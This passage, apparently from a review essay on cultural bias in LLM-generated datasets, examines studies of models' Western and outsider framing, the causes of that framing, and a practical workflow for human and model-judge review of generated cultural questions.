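The models rank the facets in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.93 between their shares. Their errors, however, have a correlation above 0.99 because both models have a large negative error for architecture, the subject of 70% of the people's answers. This shared error outweighs the small differences between the models.

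The real data follows the same pattern, with architecture at 45% and no other facet above 15% on average. With those averages, two models with unrelated preferences would still correlate at about 0.97 if their shares for the other facets typically differed from an even 9% by about two percentage points. The paper describes the models' output as balanced and encyclopedic.

The models may still have a bias in common, since they learned from much of the same text, but the 0.97 isn't evidence of it. A better test would compare the models' shares with each other, without subtracting anything, to see whether the models favour the same facets in the same countries.

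The evidence for a "tourist gaze" has a similar weakness. Religious rituals and fashion, two of the supposedly exotic subjects, have shares of only 3.4% and 1.5% in people's answers, so any description that covers all subjects evenly will overstate them. It will overstate sport even more, although sport is not an exotic subject.

### Different questions, different counts

The models' descriptions probably covered topics evenly because the prompts called for broad answers. People had to say what mattered most to them, while the models got prompts such as "Tell me everything you know about" a country, and only 18 of the 85 prompts mentioned culture. A reply that covers food, history, sport and clothing is a reasonable answer to such a request. The researchers acknowledge the difference and defend it by noting that real users write such prompts. That is a fair reason to study the replies, but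 the broad prompts make them a poor measure of the weight a model gives each topic.

The researchers also counted model responses and survey answers differently. They listed every facet in a model's response, but the published percentages show that they counted each person's answer only once. In Japan, for example, 55.63% is exactly 178 of the 320 respondents, and the other countries' figures fit their numbers of respondents in the same way. The printed instructions for sorting the survey answers also specify a single category. One French respondent named bread, wine, cheese, berets, gestures and a grumbling tone of voice. This answer counts towards one facet in the distribution, but the same sentence from a model would have counted towards three. This difference alone would make the models' responses look more evenly spread across facets than the people's answers.

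Giving each answer a single label may also explain why architecture is so far ahead. The sorting program put "shrines and temples" under architecture, along with an Indian answer that named two Hindu holy sites. The people who gave these answers may have been thinking of worship rather than buildings. When van Liemt and colleagues asked respondents to choose the three identities most important to their culture from a list, religion or tradition came first, with 48%. The two questions aren't directly comparable, but this result suggests that 3.4% understates religion's place in people's lives. The open question mentions artifacts first, which may also have encouraged people to name objects and places.

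Many of the survey answers also named things that foreigners already associate with the country, such as the Colosseum and Vesuvius, the Berlin Wall and, in one French answer, the baguette, the beret and snails. People who are asked to describe their culture may give the version that foreigners know, especially when describing it to a stranger in a few words. So recruiting local people isn't enough to get an insider's questions. Asking them for a situation from their own life, as in the request that led to the tissue packets example from Singapore, is more likely to work.

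### When a true association becomes a stereotype

Filter coffee is popular in South India, and a question about it need not be a stereotype. Whether it is one depends on what must be true for the label to be correct. These three invented items, all labeled "filter coffee", show the difference.

| Question | What the label relies on |
|---|---|
| Which South Indian drink is brewed in a two-chamber metal pot and mixed with hot milk? | How the drink is made |
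| Which hot drink do people in Chennai most often have in the morning? | How many people drink it |
| Rajeev lives in Chennai. What does he drink in the morning? | Where Rajeev lives |

Someone in Chennai who drinks only tea can easily answer the first question. The second is acceptable if the team has evidence about what people drink, which may show that the answer is tea. The third is a stereotype because it treats a habit of the group as a fact about one person. It makes "tea" a wrong answer, even though many people in Rajeev's position would give that answer. This is a problem whether or not the association is insulting, and the one with coffee is unlikely to offend anyone.

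*The Culture Within* (2026), which describes a dataset of national norms, makes a similar distinction. It warns that such norms become stereotypes if readers take them as rules that everyone follows, so it presents each one as a common expectation. That wording helps, but "people usually" is still a claim about how common something is, and someone has to check it. Weaker hedges, such as the "might" in statements that Tonga and colleagues collected, don't solve the problem either, because they leave a question without a definite answer.

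*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* recommends dropping questions about what people usually do, such as a *BLEnD* question about what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. Statements like "young Spaniards drink rum and cola" allow for exceptions, so people can disagree about them without anyone being wrong, and the recorded answer tends towards the stereotype. The paper's guidelines require each question to have a single factual answer that anyone who grew up in the country would know.

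This rule excludes most stereotypes, but also most questions about everyday life. The guidelines' examples of good questions are who the first king was and in what year the republican revolution took place. School exams already cover such facts. For customs, it seems better to keep the question, state whose habit it is, and record how many people gave each answer.

Whether a statement is a stereotype depends on the country as well as the wording. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) treats a stereotype as a generalised belief that several members of a culture share, so a statement can be a familiar stereotype in the United States and unknown in China. The study tested whether four models could predict if people in a given country would recognise a statement as a stereotype, and they answered yes far too often. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 correctly rejected only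 13% of the statements that were not recognised stereotypes in the United States. Every statement in the test was a stereotype somewhere, so the result doesn't show how often a model would flag a harmless question. But it suggests that generators are bad at identifying which associations have become clichés in a particular country.

A set of questions can be stereotypical even when each question is fair. One question about jasmine in South India is fine, but if a fifth of the questions mention jasmine, filter coffee or Kathakali, the dataset gives the same impression as the stories that the Indian readers complained about. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool built at Google DeepMind that has the model list well-known stories to avoid before it plans a new one. A team could adapt this by asking the generator for the ten most obvious associations with a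 place, then limiting each to a question or two. Banning them all would be a mistake, since people in France do eat baguettes and some consider them important.

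## How far the generator's frame is Western, and where it comes from

*BLEnD* includes questions about the main dish for Thanksgiving in Iran and the country's most popular Christmas song. Saffari and colleagues quote both as having little or no relevance to Iranian culture, although Iran's Christian minority does celebrate Christmas.

Myung and colleagues told the native annotators who wrote the questions to avoid stereotypes. The researchers then deleted duplicates and questions that could apply to only one place, turned the rest into 500 templates with the words "your country", and put each country's name into every template. A question about Thanksgiving makes sense for an American, or for a Korean writing in English about Chuseok, a harvest festival that English speakers often call Korean Thanksgiving. But the template also produced the same question for Iran, Algeria and Ethiopia.

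Annotators could mark a question as "not applicable to our culture", and the researchers excluded any question with this mark from the multiple-choice set. The short-answer set still has all 500 questions for every country.

A dataset can therefore have a Western frame even if no model wrote it. A template and a list of countries can produce that frame, and the crowdworkers who wrote CommonsenseQA's questions filled them with American places without any template. For generated data, it matters whether models also default to Western life and, if so, why.

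### Where models land on a map of values

The best-known evidence comes from surveys. Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which social scientists use to compare countries' values. It turns answers to ten questions, on subjects such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride, into two coordinates. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality, and the other from traditional to secular values. When GPT-4o answered as an average human being, its position was 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

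A prompt for generating questions nearly always names a country, so the second half of the study is more relevant here. The researchers repeated the survey but told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the real answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan's answers fell to 0.36. But the instruction didn't help for 29% of countries, and for Finland it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43.

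The views a model expresses on abortion or authority are also weak evidence of what questions it would write about food or weddings. *The Culture Within* is more relevant because it tested three newer models on everyday situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' advice fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. In all three models, naming the United States also changed the model's internal activity less than naming any other country tested.

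Some of that gap may come from the test. Its norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website, and a guide for Australian readers is likely to concentrate on customs that differ from theirs. A model that defaults to the customs of English-speaking countries would fail on the Atlas's customs more often than on a random sample. The Google study *Cultural Authenticity* used a different method and found a similar gap in two of its three models, which matched people's priorities less well in countries culturally further from the United States.

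### Arabic posts with a missing word

Most of these tests used English prompts, which could fully explain their results. But *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) found a related problem in Arabic, with models that are now several generations old. Its test, CAMeL, uses Arabic posts from Twitter (now X) with a word or name removed. In one post, the writer boasts of Arab cooking skills and names the dish made that day. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to Arab and Western items for the gap, in eight categories including dishes, drinks, names and clothes.

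A model's score is the share of pairs in which it ranked the Western item as more probable. With 50 Arab dishes and 50 Western ones there are 2,500 pairs, so a model that ranks the Western dish higher in 1,000 of them scores 40%. A good model should score close to zero on posts that are clearly about Arab life, but most models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on posts without a cultural clue.

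Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western items. But a model that ignored the clue and favoured neither side would also score about 50%, so the scores mainly show that the models made little use of the context. That would still be a serious fault in a generator. If a prompt describes a family breaking the Ramadan fast, the generator has to use that detail to rule out most of the world's dishes and drinks.

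In a separate test, models wrote stories about characters with Arab and Western names. Adjectives such as "poor" were more common in the Arab stories, while "wealthy" was more common in the Western ones. Many of the Arab stories began with a character born into a poor and modest family. The names clearly did influence the models in this test, but the stories gave an outsider's picture of Arab life.

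Models trained only on Arabic still had high scores for Western bias on the missing-word test, though most multilingual models scored even higher. To find out why, Naous and colleagues built a very simple model from each of six collections of Arabic text and gave it the same test. The model built from Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those built from international news and general web pages. The models built from local news and Twitter had the lowest scores. Naous and colleagues explain that much of Arabic Wikipedia covers Western subjects, and that many web pages may be machine translations from languages such as English.

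A team that grounds its generator in the local-language Wikipedia instead of the English one may therefore still get many articles about the West. Local newspapers would probably be a better source of everyday detail.

The researchers also tried two ways to lower the scores. Tagging the prompt as Arab had little effect, but adding a few examples of Arab items lowered the scores of most models. Seed examples from the target culture may help a generator in the same way.

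### When the model chooses the country

CAMeL compares only Arab and Western cultures, so it can't detect a default to any other culture. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models questions that let them choose any country. They used GPT-5.1 to draft 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, then translated them into 23 other languages. One question asks what values shape family life in a region or place, and tells the model to choose the place and answer briefly. GPT-4o mini then listed the countries each answer mentioned or implied.

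The eight models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. By language, it ranged from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese.

When they chose other countries, five models named Japan most often and two named the United States. Gemini 2.5 Flash named each of them 1,493 times. (The paper's text once gives six models for Japan, but its figures support five.)

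Japan leads in the totals, but not consistently across languages. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, the models named Japan 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times, but each country led in 11 languages. Much of Japan's overall lead comes from the English prompts, where the models named Japan 2,893 times, almost as often as all the countries where English is official combined.

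Japan isn't Western, so this result doesn't fit the idea that models always fall back on Europe and North America. It may still reflect an outsider's perspective, because English-language writing often treats Japan as a prime example of a distinctive culture. Some of the questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?" and "What historical tours exist?", also sound like travel-guide headings. Japan dropped to third or fourth place on politics and history, and the United States led on geography and the economy. That pattern is consistent with an outsider's perspective, but the study didn't test this explanation.

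A generator told to write about Kenya can't choose Japan as its subject, but it still chooses the incorrect answer options and any points of comparison. Its defaults could easily influence those choices.

### A narrower range after fine-tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked for the training stage at which models start to favour a few countries. They measured this with normalised entropy, which shows how evenly the mentions are spread:

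H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here pᵢ is the share of mentions that went to country i, and n is the number of countries. The entropy is 1 if every country gets the same share and 0 if one country gets every mention. For example, if one of four countries gets 85 of 100 mentions and the others get five each, the entropy is 0.42.

The OLMo models are useful for this comparison because their developers publish a version from each training stage. The table gives the entropy after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and at the end of training.

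| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, after which the models named the United States and Japan much more often. The later stages made little difference, except in OLMo 2 32B, which recovered half of the loss.

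For eight other models, the researchers compared only the first and last versions. Entropy fell in seven of them. The paper says it fell in all eight, but its table shows a slight rise for Gemma 2 9B, from 0.70 to 0.71. Six of the eight named more countries in the last version but gave more of their answers to the few most common ones.

If n is the number of countries a model named, a longer list can by itself lower the normalized entropy. Without that normalization, entropy would rise for both Gemma models but still fall for the other six, and for all the OLMo models after supervised fine-tuning, so the main finding is reasonably secure.

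This result applies only to English because the comparison didn't include other languages. Pretrained models also continue a text, whereas fine-tuned models answer a question, so some of the pretrained models' variety may just be less focused writing.

### How much of the survey evidence holds up

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, retested the value-map result. They put the same ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They varied the wording of the prompt and its tone (neutral, friendly or combative), and also repeated one version ten times to see how much the answers changed by chance. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

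NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The three σ terms are, in order, the standard deviations across repeats of the same prompt, across different wordings, and across the average answers of the different models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models, which was true for 49 of 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%). A change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units, almost exactly the average distance between GPT-4o and a real country in the earlier study.

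Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave fairly steady answers overall, but when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, its answer changed from the original in 25 of 29 rewordings. A claim that a particular model is closest to Finland therefore deserves little trust.

The models still leaned the same general way. Ten of the 12 answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten landed in the self-expression half, along with the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The noise ratio is a poor test of a shared lean because it divides by the difference between models. If every model had the same strong Western default, that difference would be close to zero and the ratio would be high.

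But the models were spread out within that half of the map. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, from the same developer, were about three units apart, and two small Qwen models scored as far more secular than the others. The ten models' average position was close to that in the earlier study partly because models on different sides of it cancelled out. The retest is better evidence of a lean towards self-expression values than of a close match with any group of Western countries.

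### Chinese and Arabic models that don't match their regions

The retest found no pattern of Chinese text pulling models towards China or Arabic text pulling them towards the Arab countries, as would be expected if training text determined a model's values. All three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, landed in the self-expression half. AceGPT, a model that its developers adapted for Arabic, refused to answer the question about national pride and so had no position. When Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a midpoint answer, purely as an illustration, AceGPT landed near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

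*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) found a similar mismatch. It compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey answers from three countries, and no model favoured its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, matched Chinese respondents worse than any of the models matched any other population. It is by far the smallest of the three, which may partly explain the poor match.

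These cases weaken the training-text explanation but don't refute it. AceGPT was built by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic, so it probably learned from far more English than Arabic. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, and they acknowledge that the Chinese and Arabic models might answer differently in their main languages. When a model refuses to answer, we can't use the refusal to judge which culture it resembles.

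Training on local text seems to improve a model's knowledge of the local culture. In the *BLEnD* tests, Qwen1.5 72B had the best score of all 16 models on questions about China. But a model may correctly answer questions about what people in China eat for breakfast and still answer questions about authority or religion differently from most people there. Knowledge probably matters more than values for question generation, but values can influence which customs a generator treats as normal and which as needing an explanation.

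### Weighing the possible causes

Tao and colleagues suggested three possible causes of the Western lean: English prompts, unbalanced training text, and the values of an American development team. (Nguyen and Ahmad mention only the training text when they describe that study.) The retest adds a fourth possible cause, the survey itself. None of these studies changed one cause while keeping the others fixed, although the OLMo comparison comes close.

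The evidence that the generator's frame comes from pretraining text is strongest where a model lacks information about a culture. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced models' descriptions of 110 cultures back to the text they had learned from. The models had memorised fewer foods, clothes and other items for cultures that the text seldom mentioned. They also tended to choose common items tied to no particular culture over culture-specific ones they had memorised. This tendency would produce questions that are generic but not especially Western, such as the one GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Indonesia about what crackers are made of.

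A model can also answer a question about one country with details from a better-documented neighbour. Myung and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4's wrong answers for each of several countries and regions. For North Korea, most of the answers given from another country's perspective used South Korea's. For Azerbaijan, many described life elsewhere in the Caucasus, and some were in Turkish. "Western" therefore fairly describes what many models assume when an English prompt names no place, but once the prompt names one, a wrong answer may reflect a neighbouring country or no particular place.

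Fine-tuning seems to affect which of the available material a model uses first. Besides the OLMo results, there is some evidence that a little data can shift a model's cultural leaning. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained the Polish model on fewer than 1,200 examples about the five groups of people it had matched worst. The mismatch fell by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. Tao and colleagues suspect that human feedback made GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular than GPT-3, but OpenAI has published too little about the training for anyone to check.

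The language of the prompt clearly affects a model's answers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model could express different values in Chinese and English. In the experiments by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, the language largely determined which country a model picked, and in the debate study by Tan and colleagues, Chinese prompts produced East Asian defaults. But in CAMeL, models still gave Western names and dishes a high probability when prompted in Arabic. Prompting in a local language apparently steers a model to the intended place more reliably than it brings out details about life there.

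It can also restrict the range of answers. Across the 24 languages, models tended to name more countries in languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.84). For a dataset about one country, this restriction may be harmless, or even useful because it makes comparisons with the United States less likely.

Measurement methods can explain part of the Western lean, but hardly all of it. A ten-question survey in English, a missing-word test in Arabic and a set of everyday situations have different weaknesses, yet all three showed some lean towards the West. The open questions about culture, which gave the models the most freedom to choose, are the exception. A team can't easily change a generator's pretraining or fine-tuning, but it can name the place, choose the language and supply local examples. The evidence suggests that local examples help more than naming the place alone.

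### What a trained model picks up

If a generator has a default, models trained on its items may acquire it too. The broadest direct test concerns demographic groups instead of national cultures. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three small models on 5,000 questions from each of several task datasets, paired with a teacher model's answers. The data contained no explicit opinions about demographic groups, but all three models picked up the teacher's preferences between groups, whichever teacher and dataset were used.

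This suggests that deleting the obviously biased items may not be enough for teams that train on generated cultural data, because the teacher's preferences could remain in answers that look harmless individually. It is not yet known whether this also happens with preferences between countries.

For *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), researchers had models answer value questions that people from different cultures had already answered, then trained models on data with the resulting bias. Performance on closely related classification tasks fell for every culture. The models' answers differed more from people's answers for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish culture, and the researchers conjecture that such mismatches caused the fall. The lower scores show that the data did harm, but not that the trained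 models became more Western.

The CultureSPA experiments by Xu and colleagues come closer to showing that. When they trained a model on those of its own answers that stayed the same regardless of country, it matched several Western countries better and Asian and African ones worse. Because the answers were its own, the training strengthened a default the model already had. The experiments don't show how strongly a different model would acquire that default.

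Generated data can teach correct facts, and several of the projects described earlier used it to raise scores on cultural tests. Those scores can't rule out that a model also picked up the generator's Western frame. A model might learn from generated items what people in Indonesia eat and also learn to treat Indonesian food as exotic, and a test of facts would detect only the first.

Other cases are only suggestive. Putri and colleagues noticed that MalayMistral, a Malaysian model, scored almost as well on their Indonesian questions as Merak, a model built for Indonesian. They suggest this may be because some of MalayMistral's training data was written by GPT-4, which tends to produce Indonesian instead of Standard Malay. But they also point out that the two languages are very similar, with more than 80% of Standard Malay's vocabulary resembling Indonesian. They tested neither explanation.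 Even if GPT-4's data is responsible, the model learned a neighbouring language from it rather than a Western view of Malaysian life.

The claim by Zeng and colleagues that expanded seeds drift towards Western perspectives is also untested. Chinese models may give Western answers to value surveys because they learned from text that American models wrote, but this is untested too. The Chinese models' developers could check by comparing versions trained with and without such text, if they know which training documents a model wrote.

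## Checking a generated dataset before using it

A generator's frame can pass into a trained model through items that look harmless one at a time, so a team should look for slant as well as for wrong answers before it uses a dataset. Suppose the team has just generated 5,000 items. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Draw a random sample of about 300 items.
2. Have people from the culture judge each item's facts, language, relevance and framing separately.
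3. Have other people answer the questions without seeing the generator's answers.
4. Compare the topics with what local people say matters to them.
5. Compare the items with a small set that local people wrote.
6. Publish the prompt, the seeds, the generator's exact version and the number of items rejected at each stage.

### What 300 items can show

Putri and colleagues checked 300 random questions that GPT-4 Turbo had written in Indonesian and found no error in 206 of them. The 95% margin on that result takes three steps:

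- Share without errors: 206 / 300 = 0.687
- Standard error: √(0.687 × 0.313 / 300) = 0.027
- Margin: 1.96 × 0.027 = 0.052

The true rate is therefore probably between 63% and 74%. In a set of 5,000 questions of the same quality, about 1,570 would contain an error, though the number could plausibly range from 1,300 to 1,830. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so a sample of 300 would give almost the same margin for a set of 50,000. Halving the margin would require a sample of 1,200.

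The kinds of error matter more than the total. Of the 94 faulty questions, 51 had typing mistakes, 34 were clumsily worded and nine had a problem with context. A spelling checker could fix many of the typing mistakes, but a person would need to check the other two kinds, which would affect about 720 questions in 5,000. In a separate count, 17 of the 300 items had invalid answer options, often with no correct answer among them. At that rate, about 280 items in 5,000 would have invalid options.

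A sample this small can easily miss rare faults. If reviewers find no offensive items in 300, the true rate could still be 1%, or 50 items in the full set. Estimates for single topics are also imprecise. With ten topics and 30 items from each, the margin of error for one topic is about 17 points. The sample also has to be random, because the first 300 items in a file may all come from a few requests with the same prompt.

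### Four judgements and a blind answer

A single verdict of "good" or "bad" hides which fault an item has. The edited translations in the Javanese and Sundanese story study were all correct, and fewer than one in five were culturally relevant. Reviewers should therefore answer four questions about each item:

| Judgement | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Fact | Is the recorded answer right, and are the other options wrong? |
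| Language | Would a careful local writer put it this way? |
| Relevance | Does the answer depend on knowing this place? |
| Framing | Does it read as if someone from here wrote it? |

A note on whether each answer will change with time is worth adding. Thellmann and colleagues included one when three annotators reviewed each of 500 items in five languages. To catch careless reviewers, Tonga and colleagues hid five items with known answers in each batch and required reviewers to label at least four of them correctly.

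The people who relabel the items should not see the generator's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers assigned themes to 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with five people per quote. The majority chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had picked when people worked alone, and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's picks. GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers had not changed.

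The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because they also had to answer whether the suggestions helped. The suggestions also made annotators agree with one another more often, which would inflate Fleiss' kappa. These were crowdworkers doing a hard, subjective task, and a person from Kano judging a Hausa custom may be harder to sway. But if a team shows reviewers a suggested label first, it can't tell whether they agreed with the label or just accepted it.

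Annotators also need a way to decline to answer a question. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) told them to answer from lived experience, without AI or a search engine, and to mark a question "not applicable" if the culture had no clear consensus on it. The generator's label can still be useful once annotators have made their own judgement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), they saw the model's output only at that point, and it sometimes helped them notice something they had overlooked.

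### Two tests of framing

Framing is the hardest of the four judgements to make consistently, but two tests can help. In the swap test, the reviewer replaces the country's name with another and answers the question again. If the answer is the same, the item may not be specific to the culture. If the question makes better sense with the new name, like the one about Thanksgiving in Iran, the generator probably adapted it from a question about another country. In the local-question test, the reviewer considers whether anyone living in the country would ask the question.

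Here are both tests on three invented items about Iran.

| Item (label) | Swap test | Would a local person ask it? |
|---|---|---|
| What do guests in Iran bring to a child's birthday party? (a present) | Canada: same answer | Hardly, though a parent might ask how much to spend |
| What do people in Iran jump over on the last Tuesday evening before Nowruz? (fire) | Canada: makes no sense | No, but a visitor might |
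| After the seventh-day gathering, when does a family in Iran usually hold the next memorial for someone who has died? (the fortieth day) | Canada: no fixed day. Türkiye: same answer | Yes, someone arranging a memorial for the first time |

The birthday item fails both tests and should be removed. The fire item passes the swap test because it is plainly about Iran, but it fails the other test because it describes the festival to someone who has never seen it. A reviewer who used only the swap test would keep it.

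The swap test misleads on the memorial item because Iran and Türkiye share a custom that matters in both countries. Replacing Iran with Türkiye leaves the answer unchanged, so the item wrongly looks generic. Testing with both a distant country and a neighbour is safer. An answer that stays the same for both suggests a generic item, while one that stays the same only for the neighbour suggests a shared custom, which the team should record rather than delete the item.

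The local-question test can reject useful questions about everyday habits. People don't ask about things that everyone around them does without thinking, and those habits are often missing from the text that models learn from. Reviewers therefore need a third answer, such as "nobody would ask, but everyone here knows". A test set can keep these items if the wording doesn't present the habit as unusual.

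The guidelines in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* contain versions of both tests. Each question about Portugal must sound natural in a casual conversation, without naming the country, and its answer must differ from the answer people in other Portuguese-speaking countries would give. One rejected example asks which Portuguese city is known as the "Venice of Portugal". Leaving out the country lowers scores, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of the 327 finished questions correctly, and 78% when the researchers told it to assume a Portuguese context.

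### Looking for what is missing

Reviewing items one by one doesn't show which topics are missing. To check coverage, a team can ask about 50 local people what matters in their daily lives, then sort their answers and the dataset's items into the same topics by the same rule. The gaps that matter are topics that many people mention but the dataset barely covers. Each topic's share of the answers doesn't need to match its share of the dataset, because a survey's wording strongly affects what people mention.

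People can also say what is missing. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked members of five African communities what they had expected but not found in AI-generated stories about their own community. Some stories contained no mistakes but almost no local detail. A participant from the Xhosa community in South Africa called one "a story anybody from any culture could narrate".

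To compare the generated questions with human writing, ten local people could each write ten questions, using the generator's instructions and concepts. The team would correct the spelling in both sets, mix them, and have other local people mark which questions are worth asking. With 100 questions of each kind, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Putri and colleagues found that human first drafts have faults too, so both sets should get the same amount of editing.

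### How far model judges can replace people

All of this takes people's time, while a language model can score thousands of items overnight. Ochieng and colleagues tested whether models' scores agree with those given by members of the communities concerned. They used seven models to write 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes for five communities, in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique and in English for the other four. Nineteen community members trained on 20 practice stories, then each scored about 40 stories for cultural alignment, from 0 to 100. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, scored the same stories three times on that scale, and the researchers averaged the three runs.

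The table shows how closely each judge's scores correlated with the people's average (1 is a perfect correlation) and how many points higher or lower they were than that average. The ranges cover the five judges.

| Community | Raters | People's average score | Correlation with judges | Judges' scores minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
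| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

The judges ranked Luo and Hausa stories much as people did and gave them similar scores, but they scored Xichangana stories far too generously. If a team kept every story that scored above 50, most Xichangana stories would pass, because the judges' averages were all above 60, but community members rated hardly any of them near that level. Community members complained, for example, about Portuguese that sounded Brazilian and a character who wore a hat to a hospital appointment, which they considered disrespectful.

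If a judge scores every item 40 points too high, a team can easily correct the scores once it has measured the bias. A weak correlation is harder to correct because the judge puts the items in the wrong order. In the AmaXhosa results, for example, three of the judges gave average scores close to people's but agreed little with people on which stories were better. With 40 stories the correlations are imprecise, and the true value behind a measured 0.40 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. Disagreement between the two raters can explain only a small part of why the correlations are low, because their averaged scores were reliable enough to allow a correlation of nearly 0.9.

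These are health stories with pictures, and the judges may do better on short questions. *JuICE* (2026) suggests they would still miss many cultural and language errors. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked such errors in 1,050 long answers by models, and ten judge models then looked for the same errors. The best F1 score was 0.51, and no model caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found themselves.

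The six best judges were better at finding language mistakes and false facts than missing context, where they caught between 19% and 31% of the errors. In one subtle error, a story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where the scent suggests funerals and ceremonies. Many of the judges' reports were counted as false alarms, but some of these may have been real errors, because an error counted only if every human validator accepted it. Adding definitions and examples of each kind of error to one model's prompt raised the share of errors it found from 34% to 39%, but more of its reports were wrong.

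Judges are even less dependable in languages with little text online. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test of five judges in 25 languages whose agreement averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, and was lower in languages with little online text. Running the same judge twice doesn't solve this. When Ochieng and colleagues had a judge mark the cultural details in each story, its repeated runs agreed with one another far more than people did, but its markings overlapped little with theirs. The repeated review in *NORMCRAFT* likewise showed only that the runs agreed with one another.

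A model judge is therefore useful for a first pass over language and facts, once the team has compared its judgments with those of several people on a sample from the same culture. *XL-SafetyBench* compared its judges with only one native annotator per country, on 50 cultural scenarios each, so a mismatch could be the judge's mistake or that annotator's unusual view. People should still check the framing, since a judge trained on the same kind of text as the generator may not flag a question written from an outsider's point of view.

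### Who counts as a native annotator

Projects define "native" very differently. Tonga and colleagues required 10 years' residence and two parents from the country, and *XL-SafetyBench* required 15 years' residence and a university degree. *CulturALL* accepted near-native speakers as well as native ones. Its annotators for Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese were all Chinese, and the one for Japanese had lived in Japan for a year.

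Annotators who have lived in a country for a long time probably know its customs, but they can still be similar to one another in age and education. The six annotators for *VideoNorms* (2025), three American and three Chinese, had lived in their own country all their lives, but all were between 25 and 29 and had bachelor's degrees. *JuICE* recruited mainly through universities and warns that its data may overrepresent the errors that younger, more educated people notice. Requiring annotators to have a degree guarantees a narrower range of education.

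Students abroad are a common choice for checking the data because they are easy to find on campus. They often write good English, and living elsewhere may have taught them which habits at home are unusual, which helps them judge whether a norm is specific to their country. But they are used to explaining their culture to foreigners, which makes them worse at noticing when a question is framed for outsiders. They may also have missed recent changes at home, and few have experience arranging a funeral or a daughter's marriage.

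A better approach is to recruit annotators who differ in ways that affect their answers. Saffari and colleagues' three Iranian annotators were all Muslims, so their agreement is weak evidence of how an Armenian Christian in Isfahan would label the same norms. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) used four Muslims and two Hindus, all lifelong residents of Bangladesh, because forms of address and kinship terms vary with religion. For a dataset about family life, age and marital status may matter more. But six annotators are too few to show much about differences between groups. The Balinese annotator in the Indonesian study gave the most answers that conflicted with other people's, and Putri and colleagues caution that this may reflect the individual rather than Bali.

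### What to publish

Readers need to know who the annotators were, including where they live now. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) reports current residence for each cultural group. Such details can identify people on a small panel, so *GENDIS* (2026), which has three annotators per country, describes each team as a whole. It also reports what the annotators were paid.

A dataset's documentation should give the exact version and date of the model that generated it, because companies release different models under similar names. Saffari and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Sonnet but say they chose it based on outputs from May 2024, a month before Anthropic released it. At least one of those details must be wrong, so readers can't be sure which model generated the norms.

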